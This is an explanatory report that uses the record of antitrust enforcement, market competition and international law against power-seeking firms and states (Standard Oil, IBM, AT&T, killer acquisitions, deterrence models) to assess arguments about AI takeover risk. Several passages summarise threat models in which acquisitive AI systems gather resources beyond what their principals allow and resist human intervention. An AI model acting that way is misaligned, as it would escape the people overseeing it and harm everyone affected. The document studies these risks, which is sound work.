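# How markets, law and the international order have constrained power-seeking firms and states, and what that record says about AI

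## The argument from firms and states, and what it takes for a constraint to work

Firms and states have long tried to gain power over others, and other institutions have resisted them. Competitors win away a dominant firm's customers. Courts break up monopolies and punish cartels, which are groups of firms that agree on prices instead of competing. Regulators inspect banks and drug makers. States arm or ally against a neighbour that threatens to dominate them, and since 1945 international law has forbidden them to take one another's territory by force. Each of these is a constraint, meaning a process that makes power-seeking unprofitable, reverses its gains, or removes the organisation that attempts it. Economists, lawyers and historians have mostly studied these constraints separately. Their record now bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence, because some writers expect power-seeking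 AI systems to meet the same resistance as ambitious firms and states, and expect that resistance to be enough.

The dispute begins with an argument for AI catastrophe that Katja Grace (2022) lays out in three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). First, AI systems more capable than any human will probably be goal-directed, because systems that pursue goals are useful to their owners. Second, their goals will probably be bad, because nobody knows how to instil exactly the right goals and nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans, quickly through some overwhelming technology or slowly by accumulating wealth and influence.

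Grace then makes the same argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals society would want, and a company that pursued only revenue might benefit its owners for a time and then use its influence to harm everyone else. Large companies can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. A couple of the supporting points do not carry over (companies are not produced by machine learning, for example), but Grace judges them inessential. The argument therefore implies that corporations are on the way to ending human control of the future. Hardly anyone believes this, so the argument is missing a premise.

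Grace accepts that companies seek power and cause real problems, but says that people and organised groups keep those problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Someone may answer that companies consist of people, or lack the intelligence or coherence to be dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI then has to include those properties and show that they distinguish AI from companies. Grace concludes overall that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that nothing in the argument makes it overwhelmingly likely.

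In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson goes further and forecasts that the future of AI will look like "lawful capitalism". In his account, large organisations supply most AI systems. They monitor and test them closely, because testing is cheap and a system that misbehaves exposes them to damages and embarrassment. Many suppliers compete, and law and competition push each of them towards AI that behaves lawfully and gives customers more of what they want. Hanson allows that competition sometimes leads firms to pollute or to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, but he calls such cases rare. When an AI system does go wrong, the harm falls mostly on its maker and users. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for the people involved but usually don't threaten the rest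 of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation behind it, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

The forecast rests on a view about why people obey the law. Hanson says that economists mainly credit the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval, and that anyone who starts a violent seizure of other people's property has to fear becoming the target of the next one. He is answering the common worry that humans keep the peace out of decency and that AI systems without decency would break it. Because the restraint he describes does not depend on good character, it might also apply to agents that have none.

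Grace's point requires only that companies have stayed roughly under control, whatever the reason. If the reason turns out to be that companies consist of people, the argument for AI catastrophe still needs another premise, though that premise may well be true. Hanson's position also requires that law and competition kept organisations under control, often enough and soon enough to matter, even when those organisations were trying to evade them. Those are empirical claims, and here companies and states can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Critics of both writers reply that AI systems differ from firms in ways that undermine the comparison, but that reply is hard to judge without knowing which constraints worked and why.

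Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, make a related argument that the law should let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, so that humans and AI systems could make many small, mutually beneficial trades. They argue that repeated trade changes the best strategy for both sides, because in the long run cooperation produces immense value and violence destroys it. They also identify many ways in which catastrophic conflict could still break out even with these rights. Salib and Goldstein propose building for AI systems a constraint that already operates among people, whereas Hanson expects existing law and competition to provide most of the constraint.

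### Telling power-seeking from ordinary growth

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes power loosely, as whatever is useful to many different agents for many different ends. Money, weapons, patents and friends in government all fit that description. Every organisation wants some of these, so this report uses "power-seeking organisation" only for a firm or state that tries to gain control over others, or over the rules, beyond what its ordinary business or security needs. The matching term for machines is "acquisitive AI", an AI system that tries to gain resources, access or influence beyond what its task and its principals (the people it acts for) allow. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking matters because a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight to keep that power when people step in. Much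 the same is true of firms, since a chemical plant that leaks through carelessness is an easier problem than one whose owners choose the inspector.

American courts have spent more than a century trying to distinguish firms that monopolise unlawfully from those that grow large legitimately. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the country's basic monopoly statute, makes it unlawful to "monopolize" a trade but doesn't define the word. The classic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966). Grinnell controlled three companies that ran burglar and fire alarm services from central stations. Those companies had divided up markets by agreement, manipulated prices to forestall competition and bought competitors, and they ended up with 87% of the country's insurance-accredited central-station business. Under the Court's test, a firm monopolises when it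 has monopoly power, a lasting ability to charge more than a competitive market would bear, and has acquired or kept that power wilfully rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

The second half of the test does most to separate lawful from unlawful monopolies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew a year later, collects the rulings behind it. Size alone is not an offence. A firm may outlast its active competitors because it was better than they were, and in the case of the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". Harming rivals is not an offence either unless the conduct also harms the competitive process, since a better product harms rivals too.

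The line is still hard to see in practice. The same report quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's complaint that "competitive and exclusionary conduct look alike", and a single practice can have both effects. For example, an exclusive contract with a distributor may encourage useful investment while also shutting out a newcomer. Francis, in *Making Sense of Monopolization*, thinks the *Grinnell* wording makes no sense, because virtually every business wilfully tries to take share from its competitors, often by offering a superior product. That criticism seems right about the wording, but the underlying distinction still holds. A firm can gain because buyers preferred what it sold, or because it took away their alternatives, and only the second is power-seeking. Applying this distinction to real cases takes evidence about what the firm did, and two honest judges may still disagree.

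Power-seeking also includes conduct that the offence does not cover. In a 1998 case over the telephone company NYNEX, the Supreme Court accepted that the company's scheme had raised telephone bills. But the harm came from monopoly power that NYNEX held lawfully, combined with deception of the agency that was supposed to control that power. The Court found none of the injury to competition that the Sherman Act requires. Deceiving a regulator to charge more is an attempt to escape the rules, so it counts as power-seeking under the definition above, whichever statute it breaks.

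The same problem is harder with states. A government that enlarges its army may be planning to conquer a neighbour or to stop the neighbour from conquering it. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, object to the usual practice of placing states on a single scale from contented to "revisionist", since a state may want more weapons in order to defend existing borders and institutions. They instead classify states by whether they accept the distribution of military power and whether they accept the international order, meaning the settled rules and arrangements between states. A status-quo state accepts both. A reformist state wants different rules but not a different balance of power, and a positionalist state wants the reverse. A revolutionary state wants to overturn both.

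A state can move between these types. One that seeks higher standing and is repeatedly refused may conclude that it has to change the whole order. Cooley and colleagues also argue that the dominant power can be revisionist. Their example is the United States under George W. Bush, whose administration set out to preserve American dominance while revising some of the rules. A state's rank therefore does not settle whether it is seeking power, and neither do its actions when considered apart from their period. In *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?*, Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont (2023) argue that conduct counts as revisionist only relative to the ends and means that people regarded as legitimate at the time, so an annexation can be routine in one century and an outrage in another.

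### Four ways to stop it

Deterrence constrains an organisation before it acts, by making the expected penalty for an action exceed the expected gain. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because when it works the action never happens.

A constraint can also act afterwards, by taking the gains away. In its case over Google's advertising technology, the U.S. Department of Justice relied on a 1968 Supreme Court ruling against the United Shoe Machinery company, under which a remedy should end the illegal monopoly and deny the firm "the fruits of its statutory violation". A court may try to do this through a structural remedy, an order that breaks up a firm or makes it sell a business. The equivalent among states is making an invader give back the province it seized.

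Removal goes further, because the organisation itself disappears. American sentencing rules provide for something close to this. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Determining the Fine* (2013), when an organisation has operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the court sets a fine large enough to take all its net assets, up to the statutory maximum. The rule is narrow, covering a company that exists to defraud people but not a large manufacturer with one corrupt division.

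The remaining possibility is that rivals outgrow an organisation that spends its effort on control, because they put theirs into better products or a more productive economy. No court or enemy has to act against it. The organisation keeps what it seized, but those gains matter less each year as its rivals grow.

A constraint can work in one of these ways and fail in another. A court may reverse a firm's gains ten years late and deter nobody, because other firms saw how much it gained in the meantime. A threat may deter nearly everyone but not the one organisation reckless enough to ignore it. It therefore helps to state separately the condition under which a threat works and the condition under which power-seekers lose power whether or not they respond to threats.

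### When a threat is enough

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. Let Y be what the offence brings in, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of conviction. An offender whom the law catches ends with Y − f, and one who escapes ends with Y, so the expected income is

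p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf.

Write g for the gain, the amount by which Y exceeds what lawful conduct would have earned. For an offender who cares only about the average result, the threat then works when

p × f > g.

Suppose a scheme brings a firm $100 million more than honest business would. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed $300 million if the chance of punishment is one in three, and $1 billion if it is one in ten. A fine equal to the harm is too small when some offenders escape, and Becker uses this to justify punitive awards such as triple damages, which some American antitrust plaintiffs can claim. Tripling exactly offsets a conviction rate of one in three, but is too little if the rate is lower.

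In this sum, f covers everything the offender loses, including any gain it has to hand back. If a firm's only risk is that a court will take back the $100 million, its expected loss is p times $100 million, which is less than the gain whenever p is below one. Taking back gains therefore does not deter unless the offender also stands to lose something more.

There is also a limit on f, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Becker accepts that fines are not enough where the harm exceeds the offender's resources. If the most a firm can lose is $1 billion and the scheme would gain it $200 million, no fine will deter the firm unless the chance of punishment is above 20%. Prison for managers can add to the penalty, at a cost to the public. Very heavy penalties may also fail to deter, because judges and juries become reluctant to convict.

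Whether a higher probability (p) or a higher penalty (f) deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If both rise by the same percentage, an offender who likes risk responds more to the probability, one who dislikes risk responds more to the penalty, and one who is indifferent to risk responds equally to both. Becker cites two studies of American state data on seven felonies, including robbery and car theft, which found that probability usually had the larger effect. A board of directors may not respond the same way, because it is spending other people's money and has lawyers to advise it.

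Becker wanted courts to fine monopolistic firms for the harm they did to society, and saw no point in dissolving companies or ordering them to desist. If monopoly is as wasteful as the textbooks hold, a firm gains less from it than others lose, so the fine will deter it. If a restraint of trade does more good than harm, the firm will pay the fine and carry on, and Becker thought it should. Such fines are a sensible way to charge firms for pollution or high prices. They are less suitable when an organisation stands to gain control over the rules, because it may then come to control the fine too.

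### When power-seekers lose ground anyway

Becker's condition assumes that a decision-maker weighs the penalty in advance. Some organisations don't, and others weigh it badly. They may still lose out if power-seeking, on balance, makes organisations shrink. Selection pressure is a systematic difference in growth or survival between organisations that seek power and those that do not, and simple arithmetic shows which group it favours.

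Suppose that seeking power adds an advantage b to an organisation's yearly growth, and that all the constraints together cost it, on average, a fraction h of its power each year. If everyone else's power grows by a factor G in a year, that of the seekers grows by G(1 + b) and then shrinks by the factor (1 − h). Dividing one by the other removes G. The ratio of power held by seekers to power held by others therefore changes each year by the factor

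(1 + b)(1 − h).

Seekers gradually take over if the value is above one and fade if it is below one. The tipping point is h = b/(1 + b), a little below b.

These numbers are illustrative. With b at 10% and h at 5%, the factor is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the ratio doubles in about 16 years. If h is 15% instead, the factor is 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, and the ratio halves in about 10 years. An h of 15% could represent a 15% chance each year of losing everything, or a 30% chance each year of losing half. If seekers start with 1% of all power and the factor is 1.045, they need a little over a century to hold as much power as everyone else combined. Selection of that strength would leave plenty of time to notice and respond.

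Delaying a correction does more damage than the yearly average suggests. If the seekers keep the same 10% advantage for ten years with no losses, their power relative to others grows 2.6-fold, and a single correction has to remove 61% of their power to restore the starting ratio. After twenty years, it has grown 6.7-fold, and the correction has to remove 85%, which few courts would be willing to order.

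In practice, b and h also change. A growing firm may attract more scrutiny, which raises h, or it may learn to steer its regulator, which lowers h just when a high h would be most useful. The formula also describes an average over many organisations that keep competing. If one of them wins so completely that nobody is left to outgrow or punish it, constraints that worked on average no longer protect anyone.

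### Judging a historical case

Applying these conditions to a real cartel, monopoly or war requires knowing whether anyone detected the conduct, how long the response took, whether the penalty exceeded the gain, and who kept the power in the end.

Published detection rates can mislead without a stated period. A detection rate is the share of violations that people discover, either per year or over the violations' whole life, and the two can differ widely. If each violation has a 10% chance of discovery every year, about 65% of those that last ten years will be discovered. Becker's condition depends on the chance of punishment over the whole life of the scheme, while the selection condition depends on the yearly loss. Discovery does not guarantee either, because a case can still fail in court.

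The last of the four questions is whether the constraint worked. It held if the organisation lost the power it sought or never gained it. The outcome was partial if the organisation kept some of that power or lost it late, and the constraint failed if the organisation kept it. These labels describe power, not legal victories. If a firm loses its trial and pays a record fine but still controls its market, the constraint failed. A constraint also held if a firm's customers left within a few years, even though no court ever acted against it. The line between "held" and "partial" is open to some argument because it depends on what counts as late. A monopoly that lasted twenty years before it fell gave its owners twenty years of profit and influence, so "partial" seems a fairer label than "held".

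Any such tally is biased in two ways. It omits offences that nobody discovered, which makes constraints look more effective than they are. If the authorities find thirty of a hundred illegal schemes and undo twenty-four, constraints appear to have worked in 80% of cases, when the true figure is 24%. Researchers have tried to estimate the hidden share, particularly for corporate fraud, but their estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the undetected schemes. The tally also omits schemes that managers dropped for fear of prosecution, which makes constraints look less effective, because each of those is a success for deterrence.

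The other bias comes from fame. People remember Standard Oil, Enron and Napoleon because the power at stake was enormous and their falls made good stories. Organisations that gained moderate control and quietly kept it are seldom written about. A list of famous cases may therefore overstate both how far power-seekers usually get and how reliably they fall, and no one can tell from the list alone which error is larger. It is better to count every case of a defined kind, such as all the cartels that one authority convicted over some period or all the attempts at conquest after a given year. Such counts correct for fame but can still miss concealed cases, so they are much more trustworthy for invasions, which are hard to hide, than for price-fixing.

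## Markets: entry, customer exit and the lifespan of dominant firms

Competition can take power away from a firm without anyone having to show that the firm did wrong. When a dominant firm charges well above its costs, other companies can charge less and still make money, so some of them enter the market. As customers switch to these entrants, the dominant firm has to cut its prices or accept lower sales, and its profit falls either way. New firms keep arriving until entrants can expect no more than an ordinary return.

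A decline that starts this way can speed up. The employees with the best prospects elsewhere tend to leave first. Lenders who counted on the old profits refuse to renew their loans or charge more to do so, which is especially dangerous for a firm that borrowed to reach its position. New technology can also undo a firm that has beaten every direct competitor, because customers may find that a different kind of product does the same job more cheaply.

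This may not happen. Newcomers must be able to get what the business requires, such as patents, raw materials or enough customers to cover the cost of a factory. Customers must be able to switch without losing too much. And the dominant firm must not buy the newcomers or shut them out.

### What markets select for

High profits attract entrants, but a firm can have a great deal of power without unusual profit. A dominant firm may keep its price just low enough to make entry unattractive, which economists call limit pricing, and hold its position for as long as its costs stay below everyone else's. Its customers do fairly well, but the firm keeps its influence over its suppliers, its workers and its government. Lenders and investors are no more reliable as a check, since they withdraw from firms that lose money, and a secure monopoly is among the safest borrowers.

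Whether competition rewards restraint depends on who gets hurt. A bakery that sells stale bread loses its customers, because they notice and can buy elsewhere. But suppose two manufacturers make the same product for $100, and one cuts its cost to $95 by dumping waste in a river. Buyers who live far from the river choose the cheaper product, and the cleaner manufacturer has to copy its competitor or shrink. Competition then selects against restraint, and it may do the same when customers cannot see the harm or would lose too much by leaving.

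Competition largely determines b, the yearly growth advantage from seeking power. It makes b negative where power-seeking drives away customers who have a choice, and positive where a firm gains by excluding a rival or by passing its costs to outsiders. Hanson's forecast of "lawful capitalism" therefore depends heavily on the law. Where customers cannot punish a harm themselves, competition favours lawful firms only if the law already makes violations unprofitable.

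### How long profits and firms last

Economic theory predicts that competition will even out profits but gives no timetable, as Gschwandtner and a co-author note in a study of 156 American companies between 1950 and 1999. A simple formula shows what there is to measure. Let x₀ be the gap between a firm's profit rate and the average today, c the part of that gap that never closes, and r the share of the remainder that survives from each year to the next. After t years the gap is

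x = c + (x₀ − c) × rᵗ.

If competition works fully, c is zero, and when r is one half, a firm that starts 10 percentage points above the average is only 0.3 points above it after five years. If c is 3 points, the same firm is 3.2 points above the average after five years and still 3 points above it after fifty.

For some firms, c does seem to be above zero. Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* used data on the 1,000 largest American manufacturers in 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences in profitability. The persistently profitable companies had high market shares and sold products that buyers saw as different from others. Studying only surviving firms could overstate persistence, so Gschwandtner compared them with firms that later disappeared. Profits followed a more competitive pattern among the firms that disappeared, but they persisted to a significant degree in both groups.

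Lasting profit may also come from being better than rivals at something. Eklund and Wiberg point out that barriers to entry explain little where they are low, and look to firms' investment in knowledge instead. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that individual firms with a higher market share had less persistent profits, which is hard to reconcile with Mueller's result. The causes are unsettled, but competition can't be relied on to eliminate a dominant firm's profits by a particular date.

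Companies look much more fragile than their profits. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a standard financial database, and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies died within about a decade. The estimate was 7 years using only companies that had died within the period, and 10 to 12 years after allowing for those still alive at the end. The risk of death hardly changed with age, so a company that had lasted forty years was about as likely to die in the following year as one that had lasted ten.

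These figures are weaker evidence for the power of markets than they appear, mainly because they count mergers and acquisitions as deaths. Mergers and acquisitions make up 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. With a half-life of ten years, about 6.7% of companies vanish each year, and if only 8% of those go bankrupt or into liquidation, about 0.5% of companies fail outright each year. When one company buys another, the factories, patents and customers usually continue under the buyer's control, and the buyer ends up with more power than either company had before. Daepp and colleagues caution that a death need not be a failure.

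Even real failures are weak evidence about power-seeking, because companies collapse from recessions, poor products or bad management whether or not they were trying to dominate anyone. Mortality constrains power-seekers only if they die more often than other firms, which Daepp and colleagues did not test. They did find that companies that started out larger lived longer, which is, if anything, evidence against such a constraint.

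### Markups and turnover at the top

Turnover among the largest companies has slowed. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, looked at the 500 American listed companies with the highest sales. In 2000, 66% of them had also been in the top 500 five years earlier, compared with 82% in 2015. The 50 largest companies took 48% of the group's sales in 2015, up from 41% in 1999. In census data, which cover far more firms, sales became more concentrated in the leading firms of most industries between 1982 and 2012.

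Autor and colleagues doubt that weak monopoly law is the main cause of rising concentration. They think customers became more sensitive to price and quality and moved to the most productive firms, which would mean that concentration rose because competition got tougher. They report that productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and that Europe had similar trends although its authorities acted more aggressively against large firms. Leading firms also narrowed their scope, with the largest firm in an industry operating in an average of 13 other industries in 1982 and fewer than 9 by 2012.

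De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reached a more worrying conclusion by estimating markups, which compare a product's price with the cost of making one more unit of it. Outsiders can seldom observe that cost, so De Loecker and colleagues worked it out from company accounts. If a firm keeps its costs as low as it can, then

price ÷ cost of one more unit = θ × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold),

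where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the inputs in its cost of goods sold. If θ is 0.85, for example, a firm with $70 of these costs for every $100 of sales charges 1.21 times its cost, a markup of 21%. By this method, the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and their average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales to 8%. The median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups went up sharply and because sales shifted to the firms that charged them.

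Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, found that the original code had dropped 27% of the available observations, under restrictions that the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations came from companies that did not report their overheads separately. When these observations are restored, nearly all of the rise in the average markup comes from finance and insurance, where accounting practices distort the measure. A lender's interest income counts as sales, but the interest it pays usually does not count as a cost. By this measure, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without the financial firms, the average markup rises only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016, and markups within existing firms fall on average.

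De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual drug companies accounted for the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry and got much the same pattern, which seems a good answer. In the wider debate, Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026) conclude in *Trends in Competition in the United States* that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers shows no widespread decline in competition. Baker and Scott Morton reply that several studies with different methods and different weaknesses all point to rising market power.

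Both sides of the markup dispute agree that sales have moved towards firms with high markups. If those firms won their customers with better products, they grew in a way the *Grinnell* test permits, and no constraint failed. But the slower turnover at the top applies to all large firms, however they got there, so a company that had reached the top 500 by unfair means also had a better chance of staying there in 2015 than in 2000.

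### Buying the entrant

A dominant firm can stop this process near its start by buying the newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and that if a rival entered, each would earn $40 million. Entering is worth $40 million a year to the rival's founders, and preventing entry is worth $60 million a year to the monopolist. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, at the customers' expense. After the purchase, the monopolist may have little reason to finish developing the rival's product, since many of the new sales would replace sales of its existing product.

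The drug company Questcor seems to have bought a rival project in order to end it. It had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and then did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses this example to introduce a study of how often companies make such purchases.

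"Killer Acquisitions" tracked the development and ownership of more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about twenty-five years. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism. Overlapping buyers were 23.4% less likely than other buyers to continue developing a project, although the two sets of projects had progressed at similar rates before the sale. The difference appeared mainly where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's own patent had a long time left, which is when a new competing drug would most reduce the buyer's profits.

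To estimate how many deals were killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues compared yearly rates of development, which were 13.4% for overlapping purchases and 17.5% for other purchases. They assumed that some fraction n of the overlapping purchases were killer deals with no chance of development, and that the rest were ordinary deals. Then

13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%,

and n comes to 23.4%. Overlapping purchases were 22.7% of the total, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of all deals, or 46 a year. If the ordinary deals would instead have matched the 19.9% rate of projects that nobody bought, the share rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year.

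Several findings count against innocent explanations for why buyers dropped these projects. The result also held when the target had a single drug, which makes it less likely that buyers were simply keeping the best of several. Only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, which suggests that the scientists were not the main reason for the purchases. Overlapping buyers paid no less than others, although one would expect lower prices if the projects had already been failing. Overlapping purchases also cluster just below the value above which American companies have to notify the authorities. Of the drugs in deals up to 5% below that value, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above it.

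Killer acquisitions remove only a small part of the competition that drug companies face. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that they end between 2.6% and 6.3% of the projects that a buyer could plausibly have wanted to stop. This estimate excludes purchases in which the buyer keeps selling the acquired product but stops competing with it. Cunningham and colleagues also accept that the hope of a buyout may encourage people to start companies, so the overall effect on welfare is uncertain. The effect on power is clearer, because a buyout that makes the founders rich still leaves the incumbent in control of its market.

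### IBM

In the 1960s IBM had roughly 70% of the market for mainframes, the large computers that governments and big companies used. All the machines in its System/360 family, launched in 1964, could run the same programs, but a customer who switched to another maker usually had to rewrite its software. IBM also charged a single price for the machine, software, training and support, so independent software companies had to compete with programs that seemed free.

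The U.S. Department of Justice sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969 and sought to break it up. The trial began in 1975 and had not produced a ruling by January 1982, when the department dropped the case as "without merit". By then other companies were taking business from IBM with new kinds of computer. Digital Equipment Corporation sold smaller, cheaper minicomputers to laboratories and offices that didn't need a mainframe. IBM launched a personal computer in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Microsoft was free to license the system to other makers, and companies such as Compaq soon sold compatible machines. As networks of small computers took over work from mainframes, IBM lost almost $16 billion between 1991 and 1993.

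Some economists conclude that the market weakened IBM without help from the government's antitrust suit. Franklin Fisher, IBM's chief economic witness, argued that the company had succeeded through better products and had never held monopoly power. The suit led to no court order, and the machines that hurt IBM most were outside the mainframe business at the centre of the case. Cheap microprocessors would have arrived whatever the Justice Department did.

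The legal scholar Tim Wu gives the suit much more credit. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for most of its software and services, which gave independent software companies a market to sell in. Wu also thinks that years of litigation and the threat of a break-up made IBM cautious, even though the government never broke it up. Without government lawyers watching, he thinks, IBM might have bought Microsoft or insisted on exclusive rights to its operating system.

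The evidence that the suit influenced IBM is stronger for software than for the personal computer. IBM announced in December 1968 that it would change its pricing, a month before the government sued, but the Justice Department was already investigating and IBM's lawyers knew it. Rising software costs also gave IBM a commercial reason for the change, so the suit may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway. The team behind the personal computer bought parts from outside mainly because it had about a year to finish the machine, and a firm in such a hurry might have signed the same contract without the lawsuit. The suit probably affected who could enter the software business, but mainframes lost their central place because of changes in technology.

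On either account, power in computing was only partly constrained. IBM dominated the industry for about three decades, and it still makes most of the world's mainframes. Control over the personal computer's operating system passed to Microsoft, which the Justice Department sued for monopolisation in 1998.

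## Monopoly law: from Standard Oil to Google

A court can take power from a dominant firm even when its customers have no other supplier. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, can sue a firm for monopolisation, as can states and injured companies. The suit against IBM ran for thirteen years without a ruling, but others have ended in a judgment or settlement, and two broke up companies that had dominated their industries for decades.

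### How a monopolisation case works

Government lawyers start by demanding documents and questioning executives, rivals and customers. If they think the evidence is strong enough, they file a complaint in a federal district court. Both sides then spend years gathering more evidence before trial. In the government's civil cases, a judge usually hears the trial without a jury.

The government must prove that the firm has monopoly power. It may show directly that the firm raised prices or let quality decline without losing many customers. More often, it defines a market and shows that the firm has a very large share of it and that newcomers can't easily enter. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. Many cases therefore depend on which products belong in the market. If a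 firm sells $80 million of a product with total sales of $100 million, its share is 80%. If the judge decides that customers would readily switch to another $150 million worth of products, the market is $250 million, the firm's share is 32%, and the government loses.

The government must also prove exclusionary conduct, the second half of the *Grinnell* test. Since a 2001 appeal ruling against Microsoft, judges have generally required the government to show first that the conduct harmed the competitive process. The firm can then offer a justification, such as lower costs or a better product. If it does, the government must show that the justification is a pretext or that the harm outweighs it. The government need only prove that the conduct was reasonably capable of helping significantly to preserve the monopoly, not that the monopoly would have collapsed without it. A stricter rule would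 reward a monopolist for crushing rivals early, before anyone could tell how successful they might have become.

If the government wins, the judge hears further evidence on the remedy and issues a final judgment. Either side can appeal to a federal appeals court and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Appeals can add years, and courts often suspend a drastic order until the appeals are over.

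In a civil suit of this kind, the judge can change what the firm owns or does but can't fine it. Financial punishment comes mainly from private plaintiffs, who can use the government's victory as evidence and claim triple damages. Google lost a government case over advertising technology in 2025. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes how Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers then pressed their own claims in New York and opposed Google's attempt to pause their trial. Becker's penalty f for monopolisation therefore depends heavily on whether such plaintiffs sue and win.

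### Structural and behavioural remedies

A judge can order a behavioural remedy instead of a structural one, leaving the firm whole but regulating its conduct. Suppose a railway owns a coal mine and refuses to carry coal from other mines. A judge can order it to carry everyone's coal on equal terms, but the railway will still profit from delaying its rivals' coal, so someone has to watch for that. If the railway has to sell the mine, it no longer gains by favouring one mine over another. But a sale is hard to undo, and some firms cannot be split into parts that work on their own.

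Courts have sometimes tried regulating a monopolist before considering a breakup. In 1953 a judge regulated the United Shoe Machinery company's leases instead of breaking it up. Fifteen years later, the Supreme Court found that this had not restored competition and told the lower court to consider stronger measures. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* (2001) warns, in discussing the Microsoft case, that a court may reach the right verdict and then choose a poor remedy.

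### Standard Oil

By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled around 90% of American oil refining. It ran its refineries efficiently, but it also got secret discounts from railways, which sometimes paid it for each barrel a rival shipped. It bought up refiners who could not compete on those terms. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust, the arrangement through which a few men ran dozens of companies as one. The owners reorganised, and by 1899 they had put the group under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was looser.

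The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. A lower court ordered a break-up in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911. The holding company had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 separate companies.

Standard Oil's owners grew much richer after the 1911 break-up. Rockefeller's stake of about a quarter of the parent company became a stake of about a quarter in each of its successors. The successors' share prices rose sharply, partly because investors could see the subsidiaries' accounts for the first time and partly because the spread of the car had raised demand for petrol. Ron Chernow, in his biography *Titan* (1998), puts Rockefeller's fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Most of that gain would probably have come without the break-up, but an order that leaves owners so rich does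 little to deter other monopolists.

The successors were slow to compete because they had the same owners. In 1917 the FTC reported that they still largely kept to separate sales territories. They became real competitors only as the shareholdings dispersed and the companies expanded into each other's regions. Even so, the break-up allowed some decisions that headquarters had blocked. Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991) describes how William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, found a way to get much more petrol from each barrel of crude. Headquarters had refused to pay for the equipment, but the newly independent Indiana company paid for it, and the process was in use by 1913.

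Competition had also weakened Standard before the court ruled. New oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had given rise to rivals such as Gulf and Texaco, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to roughly 65% by 1911. The constraint was only partly successful, because Standard held control of the industry for about thirty years before losing it.

### AT&T

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System provided most of America's local telephone service and carried nearly all its long-distance calls. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs. The government sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Under a January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents royalty-free and stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service.

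In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and co-authors compared later patents that cited those Bell inventions with later patents that cited similar inventions from the same years and technologies. In the first five years after the settlement, follow-on innovation from other companies rose by about 17%, mainly at young and small firms. But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, rivals could use Bell's patents but could not sell to Bell's telephone companies, which bought from Western Electric. The settlement kept AT&T from extending its power into electronics and computing but left its control of telephones intact.

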